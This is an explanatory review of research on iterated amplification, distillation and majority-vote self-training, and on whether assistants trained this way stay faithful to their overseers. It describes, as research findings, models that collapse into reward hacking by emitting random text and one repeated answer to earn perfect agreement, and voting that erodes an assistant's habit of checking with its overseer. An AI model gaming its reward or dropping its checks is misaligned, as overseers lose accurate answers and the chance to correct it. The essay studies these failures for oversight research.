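In most of these studies, the model chooses one answer from a short list, but an overseer's day contains long emails, interruptions and decisions that depend on earlier ones. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) notes that even recent tests mostly use self-contained questions or conversations. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) used long records of real behaviour, such as online shopping, and found that models predicted it much less accurately than human judges with the same information. The judges were also far from perfect, because they had trouble finding the relevant evidence in the records.

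Average accuracy also depends heavily on easy decisions. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's chess study, every program predicted moves best where one move was clearly better than the rest, as when a player can recapture a piece. The programs were worst at predicting people's serious mistakes, though Maia still did better on these than Leela. Most of an assistant's decisions are probably as obvious as recapturing a piece, so those decisions would mostly determine its average score.

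Suppose 2 of every 1,000 decisions could do the client serious harm. A test on 500 decisions from ordinary work would include about one of these. Even if the developers collected ten, an assistant that handled one in ten wrongly would have a 35% chance of getting all ten right. The developers would need to stage many more such decisions and have the overseer and the assistant answer separately. They would also need to ask the overseer again some weeks later, because her consistency on these decisions may differ considerably from that of people answering a survey.

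## Trials of amplification followed by distillation

Training an assistant to copy one person well is only the first step of Christiano's loop. Since 2018, researchers have tested parts of the later steps, first with toy puzzles and human volunteers, then with language models trained on the answers they gave most often.

### The first test, with a program as the overseer

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the full loop of amplification and distillation on five puzzles. The overseer, H, was a short program that split questions into smaller ones. The last column shows how many times the researchers had to consult it.

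| Puzzle | What the assistant must work out | Calls to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after a rule moves it up to 63 times | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of earlier ones | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label that belongs to a connected group of points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | 24,000 |
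| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

Suppose H has to answer where an item ends up after 13 moves. H asks the assistant where the item is after six moves, then where it would be after six more, and looks up the last move. H could look up simple facts like this at any time and always got the right answer.

Two networks learned from H. One, called H′, learned to predict how H splits questions and combines the answers. The other, X, was the assistant. Four processes ran at the same time:

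1. H answered questions with X's help, and the researchers recorded each of its decisions.
2. H′ learned to predict those decisions.
3. H′ answered many more questions with X's help.
4. X learned to give the resulting answers directly, without splitting anything.

X began by answering at random. H could still answer questions about two or three moves using only lookups, so X learned those answers first. H′ and X together could then answer questions about four to seven moves, and X learned those next. Five such levels lead to questions about 63 moves.

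X learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than a network trained on the correct answers, and needed about twice as much computation per question. Splitting a question is much easier to learn than answering it, so X needed only thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

This is the best evidence for Christiano's claim that the first assistant can be far less capable than its overseer, since X started with no ability at all. But the conditions were very favourable, because H never made a mistake, every question could be split into smaller questions, and H could often recognise bad help. In the shortest-path puzzle, for example, H rejected X's answer if it named a next point that wasn't linked to the current one. A personal assistant has no such check on advice about an upset client.

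Errors could still build up. X was always slightly less accurate than the group it copied, and the group needed several right answers from X to produce one of its own. Errors probably didn't build up much because the easiest answers came straight from lookups, so training could bring errors on those answers close to zero before they spread.

The experiment did not use a human overseer because, as OpenAI's 2018 announcement *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* explained, a real person would have introduced complications. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their results did not show whether people can break down interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to do so the way people do. They had also chosen the training questions so that every smaller question H might ask was already common among them. In real use, designers would have to arrange that themselves.

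### Splitting work among people

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the part that the 2018 experiment had skipped. Ought (2018) described two web apps for its trials. In Mosaic, participants answered questions by asking smaller ones, and in Relay they could divide the work however they liked.

In the Relay trial, which ran from September to November 2018, each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem and then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen it. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* reports that the groups solved some problems but were less efficient than one person working alone. One player remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

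Critics had predicted this bottleneck for short-lived copies of a person, but the trial is weak evidence that it can't be overcome. One of its organizers said they couldn't conclude much, because the difficulty could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. Players also had to invent their methods as they went. On at least one problem, they worked out that some turns should be used only to tidy the notes.

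Ought then moved from dividing up work to dividing up the checking of it. In the trial Ought (2020) reported, an expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of supporting claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges rejected any step, the claim failed.

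The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. For each row of the table, Ought afterwards chose the cut-offs that accepted the most true claims while keeping false claims below a fifth of all accepted claims.

| What the judges could see | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Share of all claims sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% (only two accepted) | 8% | 55% |
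| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Supporting claims and quotations, one step at a time | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Judges who saw single steps could therefore tell some good arguments from bad ones. But the judges disagreed widely, and the results depended heavily on the cut-offs. Another reasonable choice of cut-offs lowered the 91% in the bottom row to 60%. Ought couldn't tell whether splitting the argument into more steps had helped.

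About half of the claims were false, so the trial also tested whether a group would catch an expert arguing for something untrue. With the cut-offs that Ought used to study mistakes, nine false claims got through. In eight cases, the judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. In one argument, the expert claimed that a film's activists were in high school, and quoted a review that called them "rich kids" and "brats". The rest of the review suggested that they were older, but no short quotation proved it. A judge who sees one step can spot a bad inference in it, but has no reason to suspect that the expert left something out.

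Rejecting a claim because of one weak step also penalises long arguments. The arguments in the bottom row averaged about four steps. If each sound step has an independent 80% chance of passing the judges, only 41% of sound four-step arguments pass.

These trials predate language models that could have played the judges and experts at little cost, and no model was trained on the results.

### Summarising books one level at a time

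In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI combined real people with a trained model. They used versions of GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. A program cut each novel into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of about ten to thirteen summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left.

People taught the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two. To rate a higher-level summary, they read the summaries it was based on instead of the book. This is amplification because the model's earlier summaries help people make a judgment that would otherwise take them days. Without this help, each training example would have cost more than fifty times as much.

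The researchers tested the models on the 40 most popular books of 2020. Two people read each book and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of summaries by the best 175-billion-parameter model got a 6, and just over 15% got a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than those written by people.

The summaries of whole books also got significantly lower ratings than the model's work on any single step. A mistake in its summary of *Pride and Prejudice* shows how this can happen. Someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the passage doesn't make that clear, and the model wrote that it was a marriage proposal. If a summary at the next level repeats the mistake, a rater who compares it only with the summaries below will approve it. The error can reach the final summary in this way, even if raters approve every later step.

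Important details also disappeared as summaries were condensed into higher-level ones. Another program that answered questions about the stories scored 21.0 on a measure of matching words when it read the summaries just below the top level, and 18.5 when it read only the final one. Final summaries are shorter, so some loss was inevitable. But Wu and colleagues point out that splitting a book into parts can lose something a reader of the whole book would notice, such as resentment that builds through many small incidents, none important enough for a chapter summary.

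Training the higher levels didn't fix these problems. A model trained on only the first group of passages and their joint summary did about as well as one trained on every level, and the last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before. Each round of training changed how the model summarised passages, so the higher levels received summaries unlike those they had learned from. Ross and Bagnell's theorems describe this gap between recorded situations and those a model produces itself. The most reliable way to improve the second level was to train the first one more.

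The trial also compared imitating people's summaries with training on their approval, expressed as choices between two summaries. For whole books, training on approval produced much better summaries than imitation in the large model, and the advantage was smaller in a model with 6 billion parameters. People also took a third as long to choose between two summaries as to write one.

Wu and colleagues did not train a model to summarise a whole book in one step, so the trial had amplification but no final distillation. Distillation would have required a model that could read a whole book at once, and it would have saved little computation, since most of it went into summarising the passages. Current models can read a whole novel, so they no longer need to summarise it passage by passage. The trial is still relevant to tasks too large for anyone to check as a whole.

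### Compressing slow procedures into fast answers

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Meta tested the distillation step by itself. They had Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, answer questions by slow procedures that involved writing out intermediate text, then trained the same model to give the final answers immediately. Teacher and student had the same size and knowledge, so the student's only disadvantage was that it couldn't write out intermediate text before answering.

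In one procedure, the model first rephrased the question. In another, it rewrote the question to remove any opinion that might mislead it. To judge two replies, it listed the qualities that mattered, scored the replies on each one separately and averaged the scores. For school mathematics, it reasoned step by step. The figures for judging measure agreement with people, and the others measure accuracy.

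| Task | Immediate answer | Slow procedure | Immediate answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of several words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Say which way up a coin is after several flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answer trivia despite a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judge replies like those in training | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Judge replies from MT-Bench | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% |
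| Solve school mathematics problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

In four of the six rows, the student did better than its teacher, partly because of filtering. The researchers ran the slow procedure several times on each letter question and trained the student only on the majority answer. Without this filter, the student's accuracy was 87.5% instead of 98%. Practice also contributed. Training the model on its own immediate answers, filtered in the same way, had already raised its accuracy from 30% to 69.5%.

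The student that joined letters was an unfaithful copy of its teacher. If it was right 98% of the time and one run of the teacher was right 44.5% of the time, the two could agree on at most 46.5% of questions. That much disagreement is welcome in a puzzle with a known answer, but if a copy of a trusted overseer differed from the overseer this often, the differences would need an explanation, even if the overall results were better.

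Distillation failed on school mathematics. The student learned from 7,461 answers, of which 57% were right, and did no better than the original model. Yu and colleagues say only that these problems need a very different kind of reasoning. A likely explanation is that each step uses the result of the one before, and a model that must answer at once has nowhere to work out the earlier steps. They mention other work that removes the written steps gradually, which helps but still doesn't match writing out all the steps.

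This matters for repeated amplification and distillation because a group's advantage often comes from long chains of steps that depend on earlier ones. If distillation preserves habits that are easy to compress but loses these chains, the next assistant will be better at ignoring misleading opinions but no better at planning a difficult trip. Letting the student write out its reasoning avoids this loss but makes each call slower.

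The distilled judge is the most useful result for oversight. The original model changed its verdict on 81% of MT-Bench pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two replies. The slow procedure reduced this to 21%, and the distilled judge to 9%. The researchers had trained the distilled judge only on pairs where the slow procedure gave the same verdict in both orders, so it probably learned to ignore position. It used four tokens per verdict instead of about 2,000. It agreed with people more often than GPT-4 answering immediately (68.1%), but slightly less often than GPT-4 answering after reasoning (73.8%).

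A developer can therefore strengthen a weak judge by splitting up its work, then use distillation to make it fast again. But Yu and colleagues tested the judge on ordinary replies, not on replies from a model trained to score well with the judge, where learned judges fail most badly.

### Training on a majority vote

Voting is the simplest form of amplification, and a model can train on its own votes without an overseer. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model without showing it any true answers. The model answered each question 64 times, and they treated the most common answer as correct. They rewarded the answers that matched it, updated the model and repeated the process.

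Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. In one experiment with a smaller model, single answers after training were more than 20 percentage points more accurate than majority votes over 16 answers before training. Memorising the original votes couldn't have produced this gain. As the model improved, its votes improved too, which is the purpose of the loop.

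Some of this gain probably came from ability the model already had. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, the smaller model started at 26%, hardly better than its 22% on the hardest, so difficulty can't have been its main problem. Training raised these scores to 71% and 39%, and cut its answers to the easiest problems from about 2,300 tokens to 600. The model seems to have learned mainly to finish problems it could already do, rather than to solve new ones. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method fails when a model has too little prior knowledge of the task.

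They were surprised that it worked on the AIME, because at the start the most common answer was right on only 37% of the problems. They explain this by noting that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. Suppose 11 of 64 answers agree on a wrong number, 4 are right, and the other 49 are scattered among other wrong numbers. The 11 are wrongly rewarded and the 4 wrongly get nothing, but the 49 correctly get nothing, so 77% of the rewards are correct.

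That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because all 11 rewarded answers are wrong and the 4 right ones get no reward. Training on this question therefore makes the wrong number more common. The gains must come from questions where the vote is right, and from what the model learns on them that helps on other questions.

### Why voting entrenches a weak assistant's mistakes

If N copies answer independently, N is odd, and each is right with probability p, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance that more than half are right as

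P = Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over every k greater than N/2

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. Suppose five copies of a model vote on a question with two possible answers, and each new model learns to give the majority answer and is right as often as the majority.

| Accuracy at the start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
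| 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% | 0.1% |

The same procedure makes the first model almost perfect and the second almost always wrong. Developers can't tell from the training which is happening, because the copies increasingly agree in both cases.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so a model can be right less than half the time and still benefit, as long as the right answer is its most common one. A model that is right 20% of the time will improve if it gives no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time, but one that is right 40% of the time will get worse if it gives a particular wrong answer 45% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on the vote drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

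A weak assistant has fewer questions on which the right answer is its most common one. For example, two assistants might each face 100 questions. On some, the assistant is right 60% of the time. On the rest, it is right 20% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer more often. The stronger assistant has 70 questions of the first kind, so it averages 48 right answers before voting and gets 70 with enough votes. The weaker one has only 20 such questions, so enough voting lowers its score from an average of 28 to 20.

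Training also removes the most useful warning sign of the weaker assistant's errors. Before training, an overseer could ask it the same question five times and see that the answers differed. Afterwards, it gives the same wrong answer every time. Assistants that check with their overseer when copies disagree would then stop asking her about the questions they get wrong.

A little direct evidence suggests that the model's strength matters. *Learning on the Job* (2025) compared voting with training on relevant tasks from an existing collection, and voting did better overall only for the strongest model tested. The comparison covers few models, and the strongest may differ from the others in more than ability. Still, it would be sensible to have the overseer answer a sample of questions first and check how often her answer matches the assistant's most common one.

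### Gains followed by collapse

Continued self-training can ruin even a model that starts well. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on majority votes over 32 answers to each problem. For two of the three training problem sets, its peak results on new tests matched those of a model trained on the correct answers.

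The third set, DAPO, had 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy roughly doubled over about 400 to 600 training steps, then fell sharply as the reward jumped. The model had started to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This earns a perfect reward because identical answers always agree. Training for longer on one of the easier sets led to the same collapse.

The damage can be narrow. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gives its final answer as 0. It gives the same answer to an unrelated problem about a wheel. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models that had collapsed in this way performed about as well as before on programming and general knowledge. An overseer who read only the reasoning, or tested the assistant only on other kinds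 of tasks, could miss the failure.

Rising agreement isn't evidence of progress either. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared training by voting with training on true answers, using AIME problems. Agreement among the copies rose much faster with voting, but the extra agreement didn't make them more accurate.

Shafayat and colleagues found three remedies:

- Developers can stop training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. Setting aside 1% of the DAPO problems was enough.
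- They can take all the votes from the original model before training starts. The model then can't change the standard it has to meet.
- They can train only on the easiest third of the problems. Choosing the ones on which the copies agreed most worked well, and needed no correct answers.

In tests of the second remedy, votes from the original model produced about the same peak accuracy as votes that the developers kept updating, so repeating the amplification had added little except instability. Zuo and colleagues' models improved beyond their original votes, but those models were trained on the test questions themselves, and training on a small set of questions seems to be more stable. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on just the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, it soon settled on one answer to each and stopped changing.

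Newer methods try to catch wrong majority answers on individual questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes, and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes fixed. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the answers with outside tools, which can overturn a wrong majority. A tool adds information that the model didn't have, as the lookups did in the 2018 puzzles. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that without a tool, the reward still depends on the model's own answers, so agreement can't guarantee that they are right. For questions about a client's affairs, the overseer would usually have to provide the outside check.

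### Rounds completed and habits lost

None of these trials measured whether a model was trying to do what its overseer wanted, and few involved anything like an overseer over many rounds.

| Trial | Rounds | Trained one fast model to replace the group | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Continuous, with five levels in the permutation puzzle | Yes | Right answers |
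| Ought (both trials) | No training | No | Problems solved, claims sorted correctly |
| Wu and colleagues | Many, in three stages | No | People's ratings |
| Yu and colleagues | One | Yes | Right answers, agreement with people |
| Zuo and colleagues | 10 to 80 passes through the questions | Yes | Right answers |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Hundreds of updates | Yes | Right answers |

A few measurements came close. Ought's judges had to catch arguments for false claims, and Yu and colleagues' student had to resist misleading opinions. In the 2018 experiment, the program replied with a question mark instead of guessing when the assistant, X, gave it inconsistent answers, and X could have learned the same caution. But the researchers left these replies out of the accuracy score that decided when to make the puzzles harder, since they are easy to predict and don't show that X has mastered the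 task. They didn't report separately how well X learned when to give them.

Accuracy can rise while a habit of this kind disappears, and voting makes that more likely. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority vote discards every minority answer, however good. Suppose an assistant that reads "Cancel dinner with Anna and put me on the earlier flight" checks with the client 30% of the time. If five copies vote and the next model learns from the result, that model will check 16% of the time. The rate falls to 3% after a second round and 0.04% after a third. Most requests don't need a check, so the assistant's average score would hardly change, and might improve if voting removed mistakes elsewhere.

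Developers could test for this with little effort by giving the first overseer a rare, harmless habit, such as asking for confirmation whenever a request mentions two cities, and counting how often each new assistant keeps it. If every round preserved the habit in 95% of the remaining cases, developers would see little loss in a one-round trial, but only about 60% of the habit would remain after ten rounds.
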